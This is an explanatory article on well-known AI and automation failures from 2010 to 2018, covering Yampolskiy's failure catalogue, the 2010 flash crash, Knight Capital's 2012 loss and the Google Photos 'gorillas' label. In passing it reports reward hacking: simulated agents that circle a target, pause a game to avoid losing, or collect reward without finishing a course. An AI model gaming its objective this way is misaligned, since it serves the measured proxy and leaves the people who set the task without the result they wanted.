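# Notable AI failures from 2010 to 2018 and what they have in common

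## What counts as an AI failure, and who listed them

An AI failure occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or any automated decision system, does not do what people built or deployed it to do. Between 2010 and 2018, journalists, regulators and researchers reported a series of these failures in fields as different as share trading, medicine and self-driving cars, and some became standard examples of AI going wrong. Researchers also began to collect them. One early list, by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, included rules for what belongs on it, but several of its entries break those rules.

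### The basic terms, in a spam filter

Suppose a company wants an email filter that lets honest mail through and removes junk. No computer can measure that goal directly, so the engineers need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. They choose presses of the "report spam" button. Every old message that somebody reported gets the label "spam", and every other message gets the label "not spam". A label is the answer that comes with a training example, which the system learns to reproduce. Training adjusts the filter to reduce the number of messages on which its answer differs from the label. That number is the filter's objective, the quantity its builders set it to make as large or as small as possible. The proxy is slightly inaccurate because people report newsletters they signed up for and don't report junk they never open.

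Suppose nearly all the junk in the training messages arrived between midnight and five in the morning, when the company's customers were asleep. The hour of arrival predicts the label very well, so the filter may come to rely on it. The hour is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not for the reason people intended, and so fails elsewhere. Testing the filter on more messages from the same months will not expose the shortcut, because they follow the same pattern. Then the company opens an office in Singapore, and genuine orders start to arrive at 3 a.m. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. The unchanged filter now throws away these orders.

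Engineers distinguish errors from failures. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) takes its definition of failure from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: a system or component does not, or cannot, perform its expected function over a specified time and under specified conditions. An error is a static condition that may lead to a failure. The filter's dependence on the hour is therefore an error from the day training ends, and the first failure comes months later, when a real order lands in the junk folder. Somebody could have found and removed the error during those months.

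Leveson's definition covers only specified conditions, so if the engineers specified a filter for a business in one time zone, the lost order falls outside the specification and does not count as a failure. The wider definition, based on what people deployed the system to do, does count it. It seems better for AI systems because in many disputed cases the software met its specification and the problem was in the specification.

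### Yampolskiy's catalogue

The list first appeared in October 2016 in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), with sixteen failures, the earliest from 1959. (The co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, appears to be a joke about word-processing software.) The list supports the argument that AI failures will become more frequent and serious as systems become more capable, and that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery. Yampolskiy (2018) published an enlarged version in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, in the journal *Foresight* in November 2018, and presented it as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. Scott and Yampolskiy say that version has several dozen entries. Yampolskiy also wrote a twenty-entry version for general readers, *AI Will Fail, Like Everything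 Else, Eventually*, published by Mind Matters.

The list follows three rules. An entry must be a failure of the intelligence the system was meant to exhibit. Only the first occurrence of each kind of failure counts, although the same problems recur in later years. The list also excludes failures caused by hacking or other intentional acts. The first rule matters most. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker point out that software and industrial robots have caused accidents, some of them deadly, since the early days of both, but they leave these out because the accidents did not come from anything intelligent in the machine. They add that most of the "AI failures" in the press turn out on closer examination to have other causes. The Mind Matters version names two, bugs in code and mistakes in design.

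They concede that the boundary is loose. On the most extreme reading, any program with an "if" statement is a narrow form of AI and each of its bugs is an AI failure, so the list could grow almost endlessly. It stays at sixteen or twenty entries because the person compiling it judges what to include.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker then divide failures into mistakes during the learning phase and mistakes during the performance phase. In a learning mistake, the system learns a function that correlates with the one its designers wanted but differs from it, as the spam filter did when it learned the hour of arrival. They also put badly designed objectives here, with examples from the research literature: a simulated cyclist that rode in circles around its target, a game-playing program that paused the game to avoid losing, and a simulated footballer that touched the ball repeatedly to collect credit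 for possession. The performance phase is a catch-all category, about which they write only that a system "may succumb to a number of possible causes", with references to other papers.

The division is also hard to apply. The filter's mistake arises during learning but does its damage during performance, so the failure could be classified under either phase, depending on whether people go by its origin or its damage. In Leveson's terms, an error in the learning phase led to a failure in the performance phase. Hand-written programs have no learning phase, so the first category doesn't apply to much of automated decision-making.

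The table sorts the entries from 2010 onward by field. Yampolskiy ordered them by year, and neither of these two versions goes past 2016.

| Field | Entries in Yampolskiy and Spellchecker | Further entries in Mind Matters |
|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Trading software and the "flash crash" (2010) | |
| Language | Assistant that took "call me an ambulance" as a request for a nickname (2011); unsuitable automatic email replies (2015); abusive Twitter chatbot (2016) | |
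| Images and video | Networks that saw objects in visual noise (2013); photo tagger that labelled Black people as gorillas (2015); content filter that let adult material through (2015) | Beauty-contest judge that rated dark-skinned entrants lower (2016) |
| Medicine | | System that rated asthma patients as lower risk (2015) |
| Criminal justice | Reoffending score with a racial bias (2016) | |
| Games | Game characters that designed unauthorised weapons (2016); Go program that lost a game (2016) | Agent that exploited its reward without completing the course (2016) |
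| Robots and vehicles | Factory robot that killed a man (2015); patrol robot that hit a child (2016); fatal self-driving car crash (2016) | |

### The list against its own rules

Some of these entries don't fit the rules well. The same paper that lists a Go program for losing one game presents it in the introduction as a triumph for beating the world champion. The 1959 entry records that a program called General Problem Solver did not solve real-world problems, which is more a limitation than an event. The agent that exploited its reward did so because people had written a poor objective. That is a design mistake, which the Mind Matters version claims to leave out. Applying that rule strictly would remove one of the most instructive entries.

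On 29 June 2015 a factory robot fatally injured a technician at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, near Kassel in Germany. The technician, whose age the reports give as 21 or 22, was installing the robot on a new production line for electric motors. According to The Local's *Assembly robot crushes worker at Volkswagen* (2015), he was standing in the production area with the robot while others stood outside. The robot started up, grabbed him and pressed him against a metal slab, and he died of chest injuries. He worked for a firm from Meissen in Saxony, which also owned the robot. Volkswagen had not yet taken it over.

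Volkswagen's spokesman, Heiko Hillwig, said the company's initial conclusions pointed to human error rather than a problem with the robot, according to Fox Business' *Robot grabs worker, causing fatal injuries at Volkswagen plant in Germany*. DW's *Volkswagen* (2015) also reported human error as the "likely" cause. *Robot Kills Technician At German VW Plant* (2015) reported that Volkswagen denied any technical defect and said the machine was not one of its new lightweight robots, which assist workers on the line. The company was more cautious with the German trade paper Automobilwoche, saying that the accident had happened in the line's safety zone "for reasons still unexplained" and that the authorities had not finished their inquiry.

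Prosecutors opened an investigation, though the reports differ on its significance. WTVR's *Car assembly line robot kills worker in Germany* (2015) described it as a procedural step, required to release the body after a non-natural death and meant to rule out criminal culpability. Johnson (2015), in *Robot Crushes Contractor to Death at VW Motor Plant in Germany*, wrote that the Kassel prosecutors were looking into possible negligence and would then decide whether to charge anybody. None of these reports gives an outcome. A workplace-safety article from the US public health agency, CDC's *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker*, left open whether engineering error or human error was to blame. "Human error" therefore remains the early opinion of a company with an interest in the answer. No account mentions perception, learning or decision-making by the robot.

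The entry therefore breaks the rule about intended intelligence. By Yampolskiy's own evidence, it also breaks the rule about first occurrences. The 2016 paper traces deadly robot accidents back to the early days of the technology, and Scott and Yampolskiy mention a 2,500-pound robot that killed an operator in 1984. If such deaths count as AI failures, the 2015 death came decades after the first.

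Scott and Yampolskiy nevertheless list the death again. They argue that borderline software can still show how AI might fail, because what counts as AI keeps changing. They quote the AI pioneer John McCarthy's complaint that "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." Their argument is fair when someone has established how a system failed. Nobody had done so in this case, at least publicly, yet they classify the death as negligent and as originating in the robot's design.

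Later collections also include the case. An incident database is a public collection of reported harms or near-harms involving AI systems. One of the best known, the AI Incident Database, lists the death as *Incident 24*, with 27 press reports attached. The entry's heading names Volkswagen as the alleged developer and deployer of an AI system and gives the date as July 2014. Further down, an annotator has recorded the correct date and the remark "no AI linked to the robot".

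### The tank classifier

Yampolskiy opens his account of learning mistakes with an example that may never have happened. In the usual telling, the US Army had a neural network trained to find tanks in photographs, and it did so perfectly. Then somebody noticed that all the pictures with tanks came from cloudy days and all those without came from sunny ones. The network had learned a shortcut, telling cloudy days from sunny ones instead of finding tanks. In the Mind Matters version of his account, Yampolskiy cites a 2008 chapter by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who told the same story in a post that year and said there that he had never tracked down an original source.

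The fullest inquiry, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collects conflicting versions of the story going back to 1992. In Yudkowsky's version, the tanks were photographed under cloud. The MIT neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio described a different task to the *New York Times* in 2017, with American tanks in sunshine and Russian tanks under cloud. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed two rolls of film that had been developed differently. In other versions the network responds to the trees, or to the angle of the shadows because the army used the range only in the morning. In one the tanks are plywood. Sometimes the researchers catch the mistake within hours, and sometimes the Pentagon returns the system after it does no better than chance in tests.

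Several people searched for a primary source for the tank story for more than five years and found only secondary sources that cited one another. The earliest printed version, a 1992 article quoted in *Detecting Tanks*, already calls the story a "legend". The article also predates a set of tank photographs that had seemed to be a possible match for the original study, which rules them out. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about some early neural-network research at a conference in the 1960s. Fredkin was speculating about what the network might have learned, and the researchers had assembled their training pictures in a way that avoided the problem he raised.

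Failing to find the tank network doesn't prove that it never existed, especially since the research apparently became classified. But versions of the story disagree about the task, the clue and the discovery, as one would expect if people passed it on by word of mouth, so it can't show how often the problem occurs. A newer example also changed in the retelling. Researchers deliberately trained a network badly, so that it told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would spot the flaw. In 2017 a writer described this as an honest mistake. The AI Incident Database lists the tank story as incident 29, and the reports attached to it include *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Networks do learn shortcuts, and medical imaging has examples backed by data.

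A less serious error is a wrong link in a footnote. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker support their entry on the 2010 flash crash with a Gawker article about a program that judges use to predict future crimes. They cite the same article, correctly, for their entry on the reoffending score. The crash did happen, and an earlier footnote in the paper links to an encyclopedia article about it.

### Eight cases and one question

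The catalogue is a useful index of what people were talking about. It gives each failure one line and a link, which is too little to establish a cause, and the Volkswagen entry shows how much that line can differ from the record. Finding out whether the well-known failures have anything in common requires studying fewer cases more closely.

Six of the eight cases come from the table: the flash crash (together with the trading firm Knight Capital's 2012 loss), the photo tagger, the medical system that underrated the risk from asthma, the Twitter chatbot, the reoffending score, and the game agent that never completed its course. The other two are the death of a pedestrian in a test of Uber's self-driving car and an experimental hiring tool at Amazon. Both became public in 2018, and Scott and Yampolskiy mention them.

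The eight cases span the fields in which people reported failures, and their suspected causes differ from case to case. This variety matters because cases with the same suspected cause would inevitably seem to have a cause in common. Official investigators examined the flash crash and the Uber death at length, but the Amazon story rests on a single press report, so conclusions about Amazon deserve less confidence. Because the eight are famous cases and not a random sample, they can show what kinds of things went wrong but not how common each kind is.

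The question for each failure is which change would, on the evidence, have prevented it. Scott and Yampolskiy address a similar question by grading failures from "trivially preventable" to "unpreventable", though they admit that the grades are partly subjective. They grade the Volkswagen death "preventable with some difficulty" but don't state what should have been different, so nobody can check the grade. Naming a specific change lets other people point out if it is wrong. The change has to be something that somebody could have done beforehand, and the record has to give some reason to think it would have worked.

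The safeguard most likely to have prevented the Volkswagen death is a device that cuts the power whenever someone is inside the robot's safety cage. The technician was inside the cage when the robot started, and his colleague outside was unhurt. It is unclear from the reports whether the installation required the power to be on. If it did, a different safeguard would have been needed, perhaps a limit on the arm's speed and force during set-up. Neither safeguard requires knowing why the robot started, and neither involves artificial intelligence.

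## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 and Knight Capital's loss of 2012

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, US share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, lost about 1,000 points and closed 348 points down. In September, staff at the federal regulators of futures and share trading, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). The report traced the fall to a nervous market and a program that, as instructed, sold futures contracts without taking account of the price. Two years later the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a botched update reactivated some old code, which made its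 software do something nobody at the firm had asked for.

### Futures, market depth and fast traders

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The buyer and seller of an E-mini agree to settle in cash on a fixed date, based on the index's level at that time. One contract is worth $50 times the index, which in May 2010 came to a little over $50,000. Investors buy E-minis to bet on the whole market, and sell them to protect a portfolio of shares against a fall. E-minis trade only on an electronic platform run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where prices tend to move before share prices do. The nearest equivalent on the stock exchanges is SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Traders called arbitrageurs buy whichever of the two is cheaper and sell the other, which normally keeps the two prices close.

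An exchange keeps a list, called the order book, of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Market depth is the quantity on that list. Suppose people are offering to buy 100 contracts at 1,100 points, another 100 at 1,099.75, and so on down in quarter-point steps. Somebody selling 50 contracts gets 1,100 for all of them, but somebody selling 1,000 at once has to go through ten price levels, and more if the offers are smaller. A market is liquid when people can trade large amounts without moving the price much, which depends largely on a deep order book.

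High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very often and hold little for long. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) identified sixteen such accounts among more than 15,000 that traded E-minis in the first days of May 2010. These sixteen accounted for about 34 per cent of the trading in the three days before the crash. They are useful to sellers when no long-term buyer is available, because they will buy the contracts and soon resell them.

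### The afternoon in Eastern time

News about European government debt had already unsettled investors, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 per cent. Offers to buy E-minis had also fallen, from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion. These figures come from the staff's summary of their report, which MarketWatch edited and published in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

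At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. The staff did not name the company, but others identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Overland Park, Kansas, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. The program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. Once in the previous twelve months, the company had sold at least as many contracts in a single day, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that day, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May.

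High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts, and together they accumulated about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, competing with the fund's program for the same few buyers. The E-mini fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold SPY or the underlying shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

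With too few outside buyers, the fast traders began selling contracts to one another. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of total volume, while their combined holding rose by only about 200. The staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent in those seconds. Offers to buy now covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

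At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME called Stop Logic halted E-mini trading for five seconds. It acts when a chain of pre-set orders is about to push the price beyond a fixed range, which for the E-mini was six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, and the exchange then reopened the market with an auction. Buyers returned and the price began to climb. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold roughly 35,000 contracts by the time of the halt, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes. That was more than twice its earlier average pace, and the market was rising.

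Individual shares had a second collapse, starting at about 2:45. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move, and their staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. They told the investigators that they had worried about faulty data, trades that the exchanges might later cancel, and some catastrophe they hadn't yet heard of. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew altogether.

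Meanwhile, orders to sell kept arriving. Many were stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level. When there was no real buyer, such an order could match a stub quote, a deliberately unrealistic price that a firm posts because the rules require it to quote one. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash* (a different paper with the same main title), give the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

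By 3:00 most prices were back to normal. Over 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, but more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at least 60 per cent away from it. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the close.

### How volume stood in for liquidity

A seller who keeps to a small share of the trading is usually trying to sell no faster than the market can absorb. A program can't measure that capacity directly, but it can count trades, so volume served as a proxy for liquidity. On an ordinary day it is a fair proxy, because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers.

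The proxy can go wrong because the program's own sales count as volume. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute and the program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's total. It sells 900 in its first minute, which raises the total to 10,900, so it sells 981 in the next. The growth soon dies out, because every extra 100 contracts of volume lead to only nine more sales.

If fast traders resell the program's contracts to one another, each contract it sells could produce ten trades instead of one.

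| Minute | Program sells (one trade per contract) | Total volume | Program sells (ten trades per contract) | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,710 | 27,100 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 2,439 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,095 | 40,951 |

Suppose also that long-term investors will take 1,000 contracts a minute at close to the current price. With one trade per contract, they can buy everything the program sells. With ten, the program is selling three times as much as they want by the fourth minute, so the price has to fall until new buyers arrive. The selling would still level off at 9,000 contracts a minute. Above about eleven trades per contract (one divided by 0.09), sales would keep growing every minute until the program ran out of contracts or the traders stopped.

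In the actual market, other investors were also selling heavily. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers as a group sold over 80,000 contracts net, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. Nobody has published a count of how often each of the fund's contracts changed hands, but the staff found that the program sold faster as volume rose, even though buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. They concluded that in volatile periods high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity".

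### The dispute over the cause

The staff blamed both a market already short of buyers and a very large sale by a program that ignored the price. In *Crash Cart*, a statement made the day after the report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit". The two commissions took no position on the staff's analysis.

Nanex, a company that sells market data, objected that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately with waiting buyers. If so, the fund was only offering contracts to anyone who wanted them, and is harder to blame for driving the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two finance researchers, later obtained the fund's trading data and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. Nanex's objection therefore seems to be factually wrong.

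Many people suspected the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. They selected sixteen fast accounts by their behaviour on the first three days, so that behaviour during the crash could not affect the selection. They compared, second by second, how the accounts' holdings moved with the price. For the fast accounts, this relationship was the same during the crash as before it, but it changed for a larger group of slower intermediaries.

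In the same data, the fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. The two groups' combined holdings stayed below 6,000 contracts on all four days, far less than the 75,000 that the fund alone had to sell. Kirilenko and colleagues interpret this to mean that the sale exceeded the risk these firms were ever willing to carry, so the price had to drop far enough to attract other buyers.

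The fast traders may still have done harm. They sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, as the price fell sharply again. Their habit of unloading contracts quickly, harmless when buyers are plentiful, adds to the selling pressure when buyers are scarce. The study is also not fully independent of the official account, because the staff had relied partly on an early version of it and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

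Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, emphasise the link between markets. If arbitrageurs stop working between Chicago and the stock exchanges, a seller in Chicago can reach only the buyers in Chicago. Menkveld and Yueshen offer "suggestive evidence" that this link did break. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an article for general readers in INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen explained that prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to fall. At the worst point, E-minis were on sale for over 1 per cent less than buyers of SPY were offering. Yueshen estimates that selling under these conditions cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

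This is hard to reconcile with the staff's account, in which active arbitrageurs spread the fall to shares. The staff relied on interviews with trading firms, which said they were buying E-minis and selling SPY or shares at the time. But a price gap of over 1 per cent suggests that arbitrage was not at full strength. Both accounts could be partly right, since some firms may have kept trading after others had stopped, and the staff thought that near the bottom arbitrageurs were "either unable or unwilling" to buy enough. The broken link explains why the fund got such a poor price, but it is less clear whether it explains why prices started to fall.

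In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, of spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with no intention of letting them go through, so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. The government alleged that he repeatedly placed large offers to sell E-minis at prices too high for anyone to accept, and that these offers contributed materially to the crash by making the order book look full of sellers. Terry Hendershott, an expert for the CFTC, supported the allegation in an affidavit. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, but the plea doesn't establish how much his orders moved the market that day.

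Records of completed trades, like those Kirilenko and colleagues used, can't settle it either, because spoofing orders are meant never to become trades. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin therefore bought the CME's record of the order book, with events timed to the millisecond. In the hour before the crash they found a growing surplus of offers to sell, but only at prices far from the current one, as would be expected if the allegations were true. They checked on a number of sample days whether a surplus that far from the current price affects later prices. They found little or no relationship, and any effect they detected was minuscule. They concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash and that, even if they had, he could not have foreseen it. They found the staff's explanation consistent with the data.

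They admit that some trading programs may have withdrawn in response to orders far from the current price, in which case Sarao could have played a part, and that nobody can now rule this out. Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of SPY trades reached the public feed later and later from about the moment the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to mark the trades as late, and prices started to recover right afterwards. The delay may have frightened traders into withdrawing, or it may only have been a result of the rush. The staff had looked at data delays and did not think they were the main cause. If the delays mattered more than the staff believed, the five-second halt may have contributed less to the recovery.

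The fund's program is the most likely trigger. It made by far the largest known sale, it began nine minutes before the steep fall, and its rule explains why it sold so fast. This can't be tested directly, because no one can rerun the afternoon without the program and researchers don't have the code that other firms were running. The thin market was probably just as necessary for the crash. There is good evidence that Sarao was not a main cause, but it comes from a draft paper. The breakdown in arbitrage seems more likely to have worsened the fall after it began.

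### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

There is no comparable dispute about the Knight case. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) sets out the sequence of events in detail, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was a broker in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of US share trading, for itself and its customers. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. An old SMARS function called Power Peg also did this, using a counter to stop once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it. Power Peg would now keep sending child orders after the customer's order was complete, but this did no damage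 for seven years because nothing called the function.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was due to start on 1 August. It was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

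When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending out child orders. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy, and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost the $460 million on these positions. The Los Angeles Times, in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), reported that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

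Knight missed several chances to catch the mistake. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them. Then, while trying to fix the fault with the system still running, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers also still had Power Peg, so more orders now set it off.

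Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and generated automatic price quotes from it on Monday morning, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its systems in general had adequate protection against mistaken orders.

### Whether either case is a failure of AI

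Knight's loss counts as an AI failure under the wide definition, which covers any automated decision system, but not under Yampolskiy's rule about intended intelligence. Nothing that happened involved learning or optimisation, and Power Peg exercised no judgement. The cause was a file missing from one computer, and the same fault could have caused a payroll system to fail.

The flash crash is harder to classify, although Yampolskiy put it on his list. The fund's program sold 75,000 contracts at a pace tied to volume, as specified, so nothing failed under Leveson's narrower definition. But the fund presumably wanted to protect its shares at a reasonable cost, and if Yueshen's estimate is right, it paid at least $98.6 million too much. Under the wide definition, the program did fail, because of the rule the fund had chosen.

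The program hardly counts as artificial intelligence. As far as anyone has reported, it followed a fixed rule with one number in it and learned nothing. It did not have an objective in the strict sense, since it kept to a target rate rather than searching for the best result. Some of the other programs trading that day may have been more sophisticated, but their owners have not published them. Many programs that mostly worked as designed jointly caused the crash, which makes it a standard example in the theory of accidents in tightly connected systems.

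The case is still relevant to systems that do learn. The program used trading volume as a proxy for liquidity, and its own sales helped to push volume up. A system trained to minimise trading costs on data from calm markets could well learn the same rule, because volume and liquidity rise and fall together in those markets. Knight's loss is less useful for understanding objectives than for showing how fast an automated system can do damage before anybody understands what is happening.

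### Safeguards

The market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all US share trading after a very large fall in the main index, did not trigger on 6 May. Within weeks the exchanges proposed a narrower rule for single shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved more than 10 per cent in five minutes, trading in it would stop everywhere for five minutes. The SEC approved the rule as a trial on 10 June and extended it in September to the Russell 1000, a broader index, and to some exchange-traded funds. It also approved clearer rules on which trades the exchanges would cancel, because some firms had held back from trading on 6 May for fear that one of two offsetting trades would be cancelled and the other would stand.

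The staff were already considering a different design, called limit up/limit down, which blocks trades outside a moving price band and lets trading continue inside it. It would have prevented Accenture's one-cent trades, which were instead cancelled afterwards. The SEC approved such a system in 2012, and it began replacing the single-share pauses in 2013.

A trading halt works only if it applies to everyone. The five-second stop in Chicago held back both buyers and sellers, which gave offers to buy time to build up. The private pauses built into trading firms' systems removed buyers while selling continued, so prices collapsed. Each firm's pause was a reasonable precaution on its own. The staff warned that one firm's withdrawal may do little, but that a crisis can develop when many withdraw at once. The same would apply to trading systems that had learned similar behavior from similar data.

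Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, found that the division of trading among many competing venues helps explain the most extreme prices. Madhavan expected the reforms to reduce the danger of a repeat but not remove it.

The SEC adopted its market access rule for brokers in November 2010. The rule requires any firm with a direct connection to an exchange to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders beyond its financial limits. Knight had been subject to the rule for over a year when it lost $460 million. Its compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them adequate, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule, according to *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (SEC, 2013).

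The change most likely to have prevented the flash crash is a price condition that made the fund's program slow down or stop selling when the E-mini fell sharply. The fund knew how to do this, because it had used programs with such conditions for its earlier sale of the same size. The market may have been calmer then, and some other large order might have set off a fall on 6 May even with this change. But the fund's program would not have kept selling faster when there were hardly any buyers.

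A second technician comparing the code on all eight of Knight's servers would probably have prevented the loss, and the SEC reached the same view. Reviewers can miss errors too, so the firm also needed an automatic stop on orders once the account passed its $2 million limit. The stop would not have prevented the first wrong trades, but it would have cut the loss to a tiny fraction of $460 million.

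## Google Photos labels Black people as gorillas, 2015

Google Photos, an app that sorts people's pictures by what they show, learned its task from examples, unlike the trading software of 2010 and 2012. In June 2015 it labelled photos of two Black friends "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label, which was still missing when reporters checked in 2023. The company never published a full account of the cause. Many people blame a shortage of Black faces in the training pictures. This explanation is plausible and consistent with tests of other companies' software, but nobody outside Google has been able to check it.

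### Alciné's complaint and Google's answer

On Sunday 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software developer in Brooklyn, was looking through his pictures in Google Photos, which had launched the month before. The app had correctly recognised his brother's graduation, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). It had also made a folder called "gorillas", a word with a long history as a racist insult. Metz (2021) reports in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* that the folder held more than 80 photos of a Black friend of Alciné's, taken at a concert nearly a year earlier. Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter and asked what sample images Google had collected to get such a result.

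Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social products, replied within two hours. Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* reproduces the exchange. Zunger soon wrote that the app should no longer make folders with that label, but that searches could still turn up photos "where we failed to recognize that there was a face there at all". This suggests that Google's first fix withheld the label only where the software had found a face, so it would have failed on dark or blurred faces, which may well be the ones that had confused the tagger. A 2015 press report in the AI Incident Database says that the first fix didn't work and that Google then stopped giving the tag to any photo. According to WNYC, the whole repair took 14 hours.

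Zunger also promised longer-term work on "words to be careful about in photos of people" and on recognising dark-skinned faces, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*.

Google had already had a public warning in May, when the photo-sharing site Flickr tagged pictures of Black people "ape" and "animal", and pictures of concentration camps "jungle gym", according to The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015). Flickr removed some of the tags from its software's vocabulary, according to Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging*. Yampolskiy's first-occurrence rule would put Flickr on the list instead of Google Photos.

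### How a tagger settles on one label

Google hasn't described the 2015 system in detail, but Rosenberg (2013), in *Improving Photo Search*, explained how the company built an earlier one. Engineers trained a neural network to recognise 1,100 kinds of thing, using about 5,000 pictures of each. The pictures came from the web, where a photo of a flower is often a close-up of a single bloom. People's own snapshots are messier, so from the start the system had to label photos unlike those it was trained on, a problem known as distribution shift. Rosenberg reported that it worked well on them and that its mistakes were mostly ones a person might make, such as mistaking a donkey for a dog.

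A network of this type gives each label a score. In the simplest design, a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a blurred photo of a person at a dim concert scores 2.2 for "gorilla", 2.0 for "person" and 1.0 for "dog". The powers are about 9.0, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 47, 39 and 14 per cent. The app shows only the most probable label, "gorilla", so the user can't see that "person" scored nearly as high.

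The usual training objective doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. It penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.39 gives a penalty of −ln(0.39), or about 0.94, whether the remaining 61 per cent went to "gorilla", to "dog" or to a mixture. Training therefore reduces the number of mistakes without specifically discouraging the most offensive one.

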